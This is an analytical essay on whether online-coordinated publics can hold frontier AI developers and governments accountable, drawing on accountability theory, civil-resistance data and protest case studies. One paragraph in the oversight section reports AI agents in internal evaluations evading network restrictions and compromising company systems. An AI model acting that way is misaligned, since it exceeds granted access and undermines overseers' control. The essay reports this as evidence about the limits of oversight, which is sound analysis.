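# Can digitally coordinated publics oversee AI developers and states?

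## What oversight requires, and what a digitally coordinated public is

A digitally coordinated public is a large number of people who act together through online platforms, with little or no prior membership or formal leadership. These publics can form within days to sign petitions, occupy public squares, cancel subscriptions and shame institutions. They became familiar in 2011, the year of the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and a long student revolt in Chile. More recent ones gathered on Facebook in Bangladesh and on Threads, Meta's text-sharing app, in Taiwan.

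Companies that build artificial intelligence are a newer target. The most prominent are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest ones said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accepts this claim and asks who could stop a dangerous decision. It concludes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. Governments can do more, but they also depend on these companies and run AI systems of their own, so they need oversight too. Whether a crowd that forms quickly and falls apart easily could provide any of this oversight depends on what the work involves.

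### From accountability to oversight

Oversight is a continuing ability to get information from an institution, judge its conduct and impose consequences. Most of that definition comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about how to assess whether European Union bodies are accountable. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organization, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

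Each element excludes something that people often call accountability. A press release doesn't qualify because the company picks the subject, the moment and the audience. Open records alone don't qualify because nobody in particular has to read them or ask about them. Scholars have disagreed about whether sanctions belong in the definition, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes sanctions because the possibility of a penalty, even if none is imposed, separates an actor whom others hold to account from one who merely volunteers information.

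Bovens defines penalties broadly, so that having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be one. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to press the minister. A crowd without formal powers might therefore have a role, supplying questions and publicity while a court or legislature imposes the penalty. He is more doubtful about what he calls social accountability, in which agencies answer to citizens and interest groups at large. It often lacks judgement and sanctions, and in many cases it also lacks a clearly bounded forum that the agency could report to and argue with.

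For a public that wants to oversee an institution, the definition yields four tests:

- Access to information: can the public get facts that the institution would rather keep?
- Ability to judge: can someone acting for the public understand those facts, question the institution about them and reach a verdict?
- Power to impose a cost: if the verdict is bad, can the public, or a body that takes up its findings, make the institution lose something it values?
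- Persistence: will all of this still hold for the next decision, after attention fades?

Bovens's reliance on possible consequences implies persistence, though he does not list it as an element. A threat affects conduct only while somebody can still carry it out. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes in accountability "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct", and building those capabilities takes time. Those who hold a power may also fail to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

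Access and judgement need separate tests because an institution can misread its own facts. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. They were specialists with full access, so outsiders with the same logs would probably have needed longer, unless they had experts assigned to examine them.

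### What falls short of oversight

Influence is easy to confuse with oversight, but it does not require decision-makers to explain themselves. Bovens notes that officials and companies anticipate criticism and adjust. A company that drops a feature because it expects an outcry, for example, has responded to public opinion without having to explain its decision. Consultation lets people say what they want before a decision, but it also does not make the decision-maker justify the result.

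Customers also have influence, because they can leave a chatbot they dislike, and the developer loses money if enough of them do. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls this arrangement, in which customers are the forum and refusal to do business is the sanction, "an extremely forgiving system of accountability". It is weak partly because customers often lack adequate information about how the product works, and people harmed by someone else's use of the product may not be customers at all.

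A concession is a change of conduct, policy or personnel that an institution makes under pressure. Even a large concession can leave the public with no view inside the institution and no say in its next decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems and uses Bovens's model to describe challengers as "accountability-seeking". They claim the standing of a forum, and the institution may comply, bargain, deflect or refuse. The word "seeking" is apt because winning one demand does not settle whether the institution will have to answer the next question.

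Favorable opinion polls are weaker still. A poll records what people tell a pollster, which may help a legislator decide how to vote. But until someone acts on the poll, the institution doesn't have to explain itself or face any consequences.

Oversight can also exist without producing any change. An auditor who checks a firm's books every year and finds them in order is overseeing the firm, even if the firm never changes an entry.

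### Connective and collective action

W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg, two scholars of political communication, introduced the usual vocabulary for online protest in 2012. In collective action, organizations define the problem, provide leaders and money, and settle differences among partners. In connective action, people pass a message through their own networks, in their own words and for their own reasons. The message has to be loose enough for strangers to adapt, and the platform handles much of the coordination that organizations used to do through offices and membership lists.

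*The Role of Organizations in Networked Mobilization* (Gómez-Zará, Pérez-Arredondo and Parra, 2025) describes three types of network. Crowd-enabled networks are built by individuals and scattered groups, while organizationally brokered networks are traditional collective action. Organizationally enabled networks are a hybrid, in which standing groups start or support a campaign but let supporters personalize it. A digitally coordinated public in the strict sense is crowd-enabled. An organized movement has standing groups with members, trained leaders and agreed ways of making decisions, and it is at or near the brokered end, though it may well use hybrid methods online.

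These distinctions are less clear in real cases. Gómez-Zará and colleagues compared two Twitter hashtags from the Chilean student movement, using the first 1,000 retweets of each. One, meaning "be strong, students", spread among supporters and peaked in August 2011 after a police crackdown. The other, "I march on the 28th", came from the national student union's call for a strike in June 2012. The supporters' hashtag tended to spread through clusters of people who already shared contacts, while the union's spread from a few sources to people with no ties to one another. But in both networks, organizations carried more messages between unconnected users than individuals did, and other users were more likely to pass on what organizations posted. Two hashtags from one country are weak evidence for a general rule, and elected student unions led the wider movement throughout. Still, the study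 suggests that organizations may be involved in a protest even when none visibly leads it.

Connective action can also lead to a durable shared identity. *Monsoon Uprising in Bangladesh* (2025) traces how personal posts on Facebook contributed to one among protesters. Such an identity might help a movement persist, but it would not by itself determine who may question a minister on the movement's behalf or who may accept the answer.

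Bovens's idea of a forum is hard to apply to a crowd-enabled network because nobody is authorized to speak for the network. A company that wanted to explain itself would have to choose which participants to address, and could choose the most sympathetic ones. An organization, by contrast, can name a spokesperson and withdraw that person's authority.

The platforms have also changed since 2012. Ranking systems now affect which posts people see, so sharing a post no longer means that one's contacts will see it. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of Taiwan's Bluebird movement, treats this gap between what people post and what others see as basic to how protest messages spread. Meta, which owns Threads and Facebook, also develops AI models, so a campaign against those models may have to spread through ranking systems that Meta controls.

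### Companies and states as targets

The methods that work against an institution depend partly on the institution. In *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008) studied protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1990. They found that protesters' methods varied with the target's weak points and with its ability to repress protest, facilitate it or turn it into routine procedure. Those decades predate online protest, and newspapers miss quiet disputes, but it is still useful to ask what a target needs, what it can conceal and what it can do to its challengers.

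A frontier developer needs capital, computing power, scarce staff, customers and legal permission, and anyone who controls one of these has leverage over it. Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those commitments make it expensive for the company to slow down, and its cash lets it easily withstand a month of bad publicity.

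Buying shares would not give the public much control. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters to a company owned by the co-founders, enough to outvote all outside shareholders combined. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors.

Developers can also withhold a great deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes disclosure mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

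Investors are better placed, because securities law requires a company to tell them what might go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages on threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. The law thus entitles people who might lose money on the shares to an explanation, but not people whom the product might injure.

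Unlike companies, states depend on votes, taxes, the cooperation of their own officials, and money that legislatures approve. In a democracy, elections recur even after public anger fades, which gives the public a form of persistence that it lacks with companies. But voters judge a whole government at once and may never learn about a particular decision. States can classify information, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect public records to be scarcest for defense and intelligence systems, where they also think permanent damage is most likely. States can also arrest their critics, while a company can dismiss or sue them but needs the state's courts or police to go much further.

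A state can be overseer and overseen at the same time. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain of delegation from voters to parliament, to ministers and then to civil servants. In this chain, each link between voters and civil servants is a forum for the one below and an actor before the one above. A ministry that supervises an AI developer must therefore answer for that supervision. It may also be a customer of the developer, which gives it reasons to supervise leniently or to press for things the public never asked for.

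The conflict between Anthropic and the US government shows how complicated oversight can become. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found the government's actions retaliatory. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government plainly had the power to penalize a developer, but whether it was using that power on the public's behalf was a separate question, part of which was being argued in court.

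### A petition with a million signatures

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer announces that it will release a new model in three weeks. A nurse posts a petition asking the developer to wait until independent experts have tested the model, and a million people sign it in six days.

Signing a petition does not give people access to the company's files. Signers know only what the company has published and what journalists and former employees have revealed. If the company replies with a 200-page safety report, the signers have no way to respond as a group. A million people agreed to one sentence, but not on what test result would satisfy them, and the nurse has no authority to tell the company on their behalf that the report falls short. She could ask a group of experts to read it, which would be a first step toward being able to judge it, but they would still be reading what the company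 chose to write.

The cost is harder to estimate. Suppose one signer in fifty pays the company $20 a month and would really cancel. The company would lose 20,000 subscriptions and $4.8 million a year, which a developer with billions in reserve could ignore. Engineers might refuse to work on the release, or a legislator might take up the demand, and either could hurt the company more. The company can't judge how likely that is from the number of signatures alone. For this reason, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci looks at a movement's capacities, meaning what it can do to its target beyond gathering.

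Suppose the company agrees to postpone the release by a month. The nurse has won a concession, which may be valuable if testers find a fault in that time. But the company doesn't have to show her what it did with the month. When it announces another model six months later, she still has a million email addresses but doesn't know how many of their owners would sign again.

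## How often mass movements win, and what the decline shows

The nurse's petition is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often crowds get what they ask for. The longest record of real outcomes comes from Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who has been counting attempts to overthrow governments since 2006. After 2010, such attempts became much more common but succeeded less often. Social media became a standard way to gather a crowd in the same years, but her record isn't enough to establish whether it caused the drop in success.

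### What counts as a campaign, and as a win

Chenoweth's main dataset covers "maximalist" campaigns, which try to remove a country's leadership or win independence for a territory. A campaign qualifies once it has mobilized about a thousand people and lasted more than a week, as Chenoweth explained in a talk for Harvard Kennedy School. Regardless of size, the dataset excludes campaigns for a higher minimum wage and campaigns against companies.

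Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Of these, 303 used organized armed force and 325 relied overwhelmingly on unarmed methods such as strikes, protests and mass refusal to cooperate. A campaign counted as a success if it caused the government to fall or the territory to become independent within a year of the campaign's peak. Among campaigns that had ended by 2019, about 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, 16 percent had limited success and 33 percent failed. Only 26 percent of the armed ones succeeded.

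These averages cover 120 years and hide a rise and a fall:

| Decade | Nonviolent campaigns begun | Average share of population taking part | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980s | fewer than 60 | 2% | above 40% |
| 1990s | fewer than 60 | 2.7% | up to 65% |
| 2000s | 60 | declining | above 40% |
| 2010s | 96 | 1.3% | under 34% |

Mass movements in the 2010s succeeded about a third less often than the long-run average and about half as often as in the 1990s. The 1990s may be a poor baseline, though, because the Soviet collapse had just left many governments without a patron.

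The one-year rule makes cases comparable, but outcomes can change after the year ends. Omar al-Bashir's fall in Sudan in April 2019 counts as a success, yet *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul 2025) lists Sudan among the countries where democracy later broke down in a military coup. In 2020 Chenoweth credited Hong Kong's protesters with carrying pro-democracy parties to victory in local elections, but five years later Cebul put Hong Kong among the places where such movements had struggled or failed. We can't tell from either outcome whether citizens could question the officials who came next, as oversight would require.

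### Why the reported rates differ so much

In talks and interviews, Chenoweth usually puts the success rate at about 50 percent for 1900 to 2010 and 33 percent for 2010 to 2019. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the Harvard group where Chenoweth works, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90 percent of cases since 2010, but it lists no cases and describes no method.

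Part of the gap is only apparent. The 67 percent of campaigns that don't succeed outright include limited successes as well as defeats. The lab's figure also includes campaigns after 2019, but later defeats can't explain much of the gap. If a third of the 96 campaigns of the 2010s won, there were 32 wins. For 32 wins to be a tenth of the total, there would have to be 320 campaigns, so more than 220 would have had to begin after 2019 and all of them lose. The lab's researchers name several campaigns from after 2019 that won.

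More likely, the two figures differ because they measure different things. Chenoweth's dataset includes campaigns for independence or against a hated leader, whatever the participants wanted afterwards. A movement for democracy can bring down a dictator and still fail if a general replaces him. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, which counts as a win under the one-year rule, but the army took power again in 2013. If the lab counts cases like Egypt as defeats, its figure could be much worse than Chenoweth's even if they agree on what happened.

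Cebul includes Georgia among the countries where nonviolent campaigns delayed or reversed democratic erosion, while the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, which he co-wrote, gives Georgia as a place where mass mobilization has struggled. Both descriptions can be right, since Georgians have protested in several waves with different results, but anyone calculating a percentage has to put each case in a single category. The 33 percent figure is based on a stated definition and a published list, so it is safer to use. The 90 percent figure is best read as a rough judgement about how often movements have secured democracy.

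Nobody has published a comparable rate for the 2020s. The current version of the dataset ends in 2019, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a version running to 2021 with no release date. After a 2025 meeting of activists and scholars, the Ash Center's researchers still described a sharp decline, though they also pointed to wins in South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh. For now, the uprisings of 2024 to 2026 are individual cases, and including them in the 33 percent rate would be guesswork.

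Researchers also dispute the older data. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns succeed far more often than violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein reran the book's analysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026). They found misreported results and showed that modest changes to the statistical model could remove the advantage. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for calling nonviolence substantially more effective, but not that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan released a working paper in August 2026 titled *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

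That argument is about how unarmed campaigns compare with armed ones. The decline in success among unarmed campaigns is a simpler count, and it would hold even if Crabtree and Holbein are right about everything. But it depends on the same kind of judgement about which campaigns to include and whether a campaign caused a government's fall.

### How Chenoweth explains the decline

In Chenoweth's account, nonviolent campaigns win when people a government depends on stop cooperating. Serbian security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. White business owners in South Africa turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions hurt them, and in Sudan in 2019 professional associations and unions withdrew their cooperation. A large and varied crowd helps because it can disrupt more of the economy and is more likely to include people whom soldiers, managers and civil servants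 know.

Recent campaigns have been less well placed to bring this about. Average participation in the 2010s was about half that of the 1990s, despite famous crowds in Chile and Venezuela. Recent campaigns also rely on marches, which people can improvise in a few days. A general strike takes planning and a way to support workers who lose their pay, but it does the government more immediate harm. Chenoweth said on PolicyCast, a Harvard podcast, that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth's research suggests that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than even massive demonstrations do.

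Social media let people gather large crowds before they have agreed on a strategy or built organizations that could negotiate and keep up the disruption. In *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth told Nicholasen that an effective campaign sometimes needs years of preparation, and worried that people would come to think organizing means setting up a Facebook event. Still, some movements that began online have since built lasting organizations.

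Chenoweth adds that more than half of campaigns in the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from 30 to 35 percent from the 1970s until 2010. Street fighting gives a government an excuse for a crackdown and makes it harder to present protesters as innocent victims, so some governments send infiltrators to provoke it.

Rival explanations for the decline put the cause outside the movements. The governments that survive today may be tougher. Chenoweth objects that observers tend to judge a government's strength only after the outcome is known. They called Bashir's government immovable until it fell, then said it had been weak. Another possibility is that the United States stopped pressing its allies to respect human rights. Chenoweth replies that it had often backed dictators anyway, and that campaigns have depended more on mass participation and defections at home than on foreign governments.

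State learning is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. In the 2020 essay, Chenoweth allows that governments may have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but still finds changes in the movements the most compelling explanation. In the interview with Nicholasen, which drew on data through 2017, Chenoweth instead attributed the decline mainly to "smart repression", in which governments use the internet to find and isolate activists. Both accounts fit the trend, and Chenoweth does not estimate in the essay how much of the decline each one explains.

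### The 3.5 percent rule and the No Kings protests

Chenoweth's best-known finding is the "3.5 percent rule," which holds that no government has survived a challenge in which 3.5 percent of its population mobilized against it at a peak event. The reasoning, according to Harvard Kennedy School, is that if that many people take an active part, a much larger share of the population probably sympathizes with them.

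Chenoweth has since weakened the rule, calling it a tendency rather than a law in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024). Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 drew more than 6 percent of the population and appears to have failed decisively. Bahrain may be unusual because it is a small monarchy with a powerful ally next door in Saudi Arabia, but it is still an exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. The Commons Library, an online collection for activists, notes in its summary that the figure comes from campaigns for regime change or independence, so it may not apply to other kinds of reform.

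The rule is also a risky target. Chenoweth points out that organization, momentum and strategic leadership often come before very high participation, so the size of the crowd in the historical cases may have been partly a result of strengths that also produced the win. Organizers who reach the number some easier way may not have those strengths. Crowds also grow because people join late, when a government already looks about to fall.

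American activists adopted the number anyway. In April 2025, 50501, one of the groups protesting against the Trump administration, announced 3.5 percent participation as a goal. With a population of about 340 million, that means roughly 12 million people on one day. The largest attempts so far have been the "No Kings" protests:

- June 2025: an independent data journalist estimated 4 to 6 million people, or 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the population, as The Daily Beast reported in *‘No Kings’ Was Biggest Protest in U.S. History*.
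- October 2025: the figure was 7 million, about 2 percent, by the organizers' count, which Gurulé (2025) repeated in *‘No Kings’ event records 7 million nationwide*.
- March 2026: the third nationwide protest, which OPB's *Photos* (2026) recorded, drew more than 8 million by the organizers' estimate, or about 2.4 percent.

Adding together the turnout from these days wouldn't satisfy the rule, because the rule concerns a single peak and many people presumably marched more than once. But each of the three days was at least about as large as the average 2010s campaign at its peak, even on the lower estimate for June. If size were the main thing recent movements lacked, No Kings would be well placed to succeed.

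No Kings is also closer to a hybrid network than a crowd-enabled one, because the groups leading it included Indivisible, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Federation of Teachers. Those organizations could change course together. KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the coalition had turned to getting people to vote in the midterm elections. There were more than 3,000 events on October 17, and at some of them participants marched to a ballot drop box.

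Reports disagree about the turnout. Froomkin (2026), in *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*, called the day "vastly smaller" than the previous three. International Viewpoint's *Millions Join No Kings Demonstrations for Free and Fair Elections* (2026) put it at 7 to 9 million. Froomkin is more believable because he plainly sympathizes with the protests and had no reason to play them down. If he is right, the No Kings demonstrations shrank just as their organizers turned to votes, which politicians need. On Chenoweth's theory, that could make the movement stronger. Cebul had argued the year before that the US movement would ultimately have to win political power, which meant working with a historically unpopular Democratic Party.

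It is unclear whether the October events added any votes. An Indivisible co-founder said early voting was up about 32 percent on 2022 nationally and 51 percent in zip codes that hosted an event. But activists hold events where they live, and people in those places may already have been more likely to vote early. A fair test would compare early voting there with early voting in similar places that had no event, before and after October 17. Froomkin thought some of the increase was surely due to No Kings, but that it was hard to say how much.

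### Does online coordination cause failure?

The success rate can fall even if movements haven't become worse at winning. Suppose that without social media, 60 campaigns would have begun in the 2010s, as many as in the 2000s, and 30 of them would have won. Suppose also that easy organizing added 36 weak campaigns, two of which won. The success rate drops from 50 percent to 33 percent, although no campaign did worse than it would have before. Average participation also drops, because the added campaigns are small.

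I made those numbers up, but the real ones leave room for something similar.

The number of successful campaigns may not have fallen between the 2000s and the 2010s, even though the success rate did. More than 40 percent of the 60 campaigns in the 2000s succeeded, which is at least 24 wins. About a third of the 96 campaigns in the 2010s succeeded, which is around 32.

Online petitions are an extreme example of the same effect. In *Petition growth and success rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street website* (2013), Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri followed more than 8,000 petitions to the British government over two years. About 94 percent failed to get the 500 signatures needed for an official reply, and the number of signatures a petition got on its first day strongly predicted its final total. They later tracked some 20,000 petitions on a successor site. Over 99 percent fell short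 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a reply, and only 0.1 percent, about 20 petitions, reached the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. Almost anyone can start a petition in minutes, so most have little support, and the average success rate is a poor guide to the prospects of a well-supported one.

There is good causal evidence that social media make protests easier to start. *Social Media and Protest Participation*, by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020), studied the Russian protests of December 2011, which followed a disputed parliamentary election. Cities full of young, educated people might have both more protests and more users of VK, Russia's main social network, so simply comparing cities by VK use couldn't isolate its effect. The study instead used differences in how early VK reached each city. VK's founder launched it while at university in St.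 Petersburg, and his fellow students were among the first to join and brought in friends from home. Some cities happened to have sent more students there in his years than just before or after, so they got a head start on VK for reasons unrelated to politics.

Using that head start, they estimated that 10 percent more VK users in a city made a protest 4.6 percent more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seems to have worked by helping people coordinate rather than by spreading criticism of the government, since wider use didn't turn people against the government. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phones also increased protest in Africa, mainly during economic downturns.

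These studies support half of the selection argument, which is that easier coordination produces more protests. They don't measure whether the protests won. VK made Russian crowds larger, which is some evidence against a simple claim that social media shrink crowds. Chenoweth's smaller averages could still be correct if online tools enlarge some protests and also help many small campaigns start.

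The more worrying possibility is that easy mobilizing replaces organizing. Activists who once would have spent two years building a union or a local network might call a march instead, and lose a fight they could have won. If that were common, the number of wins should fall along with the rate, but the rough count above shows no fall in the number. However, more people had reason to rebel in the 2010s, as democracies weakened and young graduates went without work, so perhaps there should have been many more wins. To settle it, researchers would need to compare campaigns with similar aims and opponents but different amounts of organizing before the first big protest.

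The timing also counts against social media as the main cause. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had been declining since 2001, several years before most people had heard of Facebook or Twitter. Armed rebellions have also become less successful, with only 8 percent succeeding since 2010, and hastily planned marches can't easily explain that. Part of that decline reflects the loss of Cold War sponsors who supplied rebels with money and weapons. But because both kinds of challenge now fail more often, stronger or better-prepared states are an obvious possible explanation.

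The decline is some evidence that a large crowd now implies less preparation than it once did, which may be one reason officials are less impressed by crowds. It is only weak evidence that online coordination makes a given movement more likely to fail.

### When the aim is smaller than a revolution

Most mass movements don't want to overthrow anyone. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) covers 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018. It uses the same minimum of a thousand people and more than a week, but includes demands for economic, environmental and other reforms. These demands are closer to what a campaign against an AI company or a government agency would ask for. A target can lose far less by granting a reform than by surrendering power, so reform campaigns might succeed more often than revolutions, but the 33 percent figure doesn't measure their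 success rate.

Protesters with smaller aims often hope to win over the public first. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, tested whether they succeed. They identified 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, climate and women's rights, and tracked Twitter activity, Google searches and frequent opinion surveys before and after each one began. They also compared places with more protest to places with less, the kind of comparison missing from the No Kings claim about early voting.

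The protests reliably got people searching and posting. With one exception, they had almost no effect on what people thought about the issue or how they meant to vote, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. Those protests changed views on racial discrimination and increased the Democratic vote.

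Gethin and Pons measured opinion and voting, so a movement could have won a new law or a company's apology without affecting their results. Their findings are most discouraging for a movement that holds a minority view and expects a march to win over the public. A movement that already has most of the public on its side must instead convince officials or executives that ignoring that majority will hurt them.

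## Why crowds that are easy to gather persuade officials less

A march by itself does a government little harm. The marchers go home in the evening and the ministers keep their majority. An official who gives way after a march is usually worried about what the marchers could do next, and he has to guess at that from what he can see. Zeynep Tufekci (2017), in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, argues that digital tools have changed what a sensible guess would be. She draws on hundreds of interviews with protesters in Istanbul and a survey of more than a thousand in Cairo. Her argument has four steps:

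1. Protests influence officials mainly as signals of the capacity behind them.
2. Before the internet, organizers needed months or years of preparation to gather a large crowd, and the same work gave them much of their capacity.
3. Digital tools let people gather the crowd without the preparation.
4. A crowd of a given size is therefore weaker evidence of capacity than it used to be.

One of Tufekci's examples is the huge New York protest of 2003 against the coming invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush compared heeding such protests to setting policy by focus group. She thinks he read the march correctly. Organizers already relied on digital tools, the size of the crowd reflected little capacity, and ignoring the march did not hurt him electorally.

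A big march used to come after years of building a movement, and now it often comes at the start. She criticizes people who compare the two kinds of march by crowd size, but she doesn't conclude that the newer kind is worthless.

### Three kinds of capacity

Tufekci divides a movement's capacity into three kinds. Narrative capacity is the ability to get attention for a problem and have the public accept the movement's account of it as legitimate. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt normal business and keep doing so despite the arrests, lost wages and public anger that follow. Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to make politicians lose a nomination or a seat, or to change how an institution makes decisions.

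A movement can be good at getting attention but weak at changing policy. ACT UP, an American group formed in response to the AIDS crisis, got attention by dumping red paint on prominent officials to symbolize blood. It then lobbied politicians and federal agencies until the United States changed how it tests new medicines. Without the lobbying, the paint might have produced only news coverage.

Movements have good reason to exaggerate their capacity, so officials look for evidence that a weak movement would struggle to fake. Tufekci compares this to grazing gazelles, which sometimes leap high into the air on the spot. The leap makes a gazelle visible to lions but also shows that it has the muscles to outrun them. A gazelle with springs on its hooves could leap as high without those muscles, so a lion that knew about the springs would have no reason to treat the leap as a sign of strength.

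Words are even easier to fake. A movement can announce without any effort that nobody who opposes it will win an election, but holding rallies in hundreds of vulnerable politicians' districts shows that it has committed people where the votes are. The million signatures on the nurse's petition are closer to the announcement than to the rallies.

Under this theory, an act's persuasiveness depends on how much people risk or give up by doing it in their circumstances, so street protest isn't necessarily more persuasive than online protest. Tufekci thinks the Chinese dissident Ai Weiwei risked more by tweeting than she did by joining American antiwar marches.

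### What slow preparation built

Her main examples of costly signals come from the American civil rights movement. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents made up about three quarters of bus passengers but had to give up their seats to white riders. Edgar Nixon, who led the local branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organization, wanted a case that could support a campaign. When police arrested fifteen-year-old Claudette Colvin in March 1955, the city's Black organizations decided to wait. They acted after the December 1 arrest of Rosa Parks, an experienced activist who Nixon thought could withstand the pressure.

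Jo Ann Robinson, an English professor, spent that night printing 52,000 leaflets on her college's duplicating machine with two students. Montgomery's 68 African American organizations, including church groups, women's groups and unions, got a leaflet to practically every Black household within a day.

The organizers had planned a one-day boycott, but it lasted a year. They ran a carpool of about 325 private cars, with 43 dispatch stations and 42 pickup stations, from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. Opponents bombed Martin Luther King's house. For a while the authorities banned the carpools, and many people walked for hours each day. The boycotters met constantly to raise money for fuel, manage lawsuits and respond to the city council's latest move.

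Besides losing fares, city officials therefore faced people who could finance and run a transport system for a year under threat, and who could probably organize something else next. Tufekci writes that the authorities "must have understood" this, but she is inferring what they thought. The buses desegregated only after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against bus segregation in November 1956, in a case whose plaintiffs included Colvin. The boycott put pressure on the city and the lawsuit removed its legal right to resist, and it's hard to say what either would have achieved alone.

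The March on Washington in August 1963 took six months to prepare. In the last two months, hundreds of people worked on it directly, and the whole staff met almost every day. Bayard Rustin, who ran the logistics, insisted on a $16,000 sound system, when marches usually rented one for $1,000 or $2,000. He persuaded large unions to pay for it. Saboteurs wrecked it the night before the march. The organizers appealed to the attorney general, who helped arrange for army technicians to rebuild it by morning. Rustin's staff kept mayonnaise out of the packed lunches because it could spoil in the heat and make people ill.

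They also had to settle arguments among themselves. John Lewis, who chaired a student civil rights group, planned to call the White House's civil rights bill "too little and too late". Other leaders thought his speech too radical, and he agreed to change it after a tense negotiation just before the march. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year. The march was one of many pressures behind the Act, but a senator who watched the march saw several large organizations stay united on a difficult day.

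Tufekci calls what this kind of work leaves behind "network internalities": the trust, habits of delegating and experience of deciding together that people gain by solving problems as a group over time, even dull ones. She coined the phrase as a contrast with network externalities, the economists' term for the way a fax machine becomes more useful as more people own one. Adding people to a network doesn't produce internalities, which come only from what its members do together. An online spreadsheet could have assigned the carpool's drivers as well as the meetings did, but the drivers would have learned much less about one another.

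### Occupy and the Tea Party

Occupy Wall Street began in June 2011 with an email from *Adbusters*, a Canadian anticonsumerist magazine, to its 90,000 subscribers. In September, about a thousand people came to the first assembly in a small park near Wall Street. The movement soon spread to almost a thousand cities in 80 countries.

Occupy Wall Street had a great deal of narrative capacity, meaning the ability to spread its own account of an issue. The *New York Times* didn't cover the protest for its first eight days, but supporters shared their own pictures and live video, and within a month they had set up nearly 400 public Facebook pages. Their slogan, "We are the 99 percent", made inequality a subject that politicians had to discuss.

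Occupy gave politicians less reason to fear for their seats. Tufekci found no primary challenges to congressional leaders who had opposed its aims, and no substantive change in policy over the next four years. Many participants distrusted elections. A single person could block a proposal at the assemblies, and after police cleared the park, the movement had no accepted way to choose its next step. Tufekci calls this problem tactical freeze. The organization didn't last, but many of its supporters stayed engaged and reappeared in Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination.

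The Tea Party was just as easy to start. On February 19, 2009, Rick Santelli, a commentator on the business channel CNBC, ranted on air about government help for people behind on their mortgages. His supporters worked mostly online to organize protests for April 15, the day American tax returns are due. Between 500,000 and 800,000 people came to more than 500 rallies, less than two months after the broadcast.

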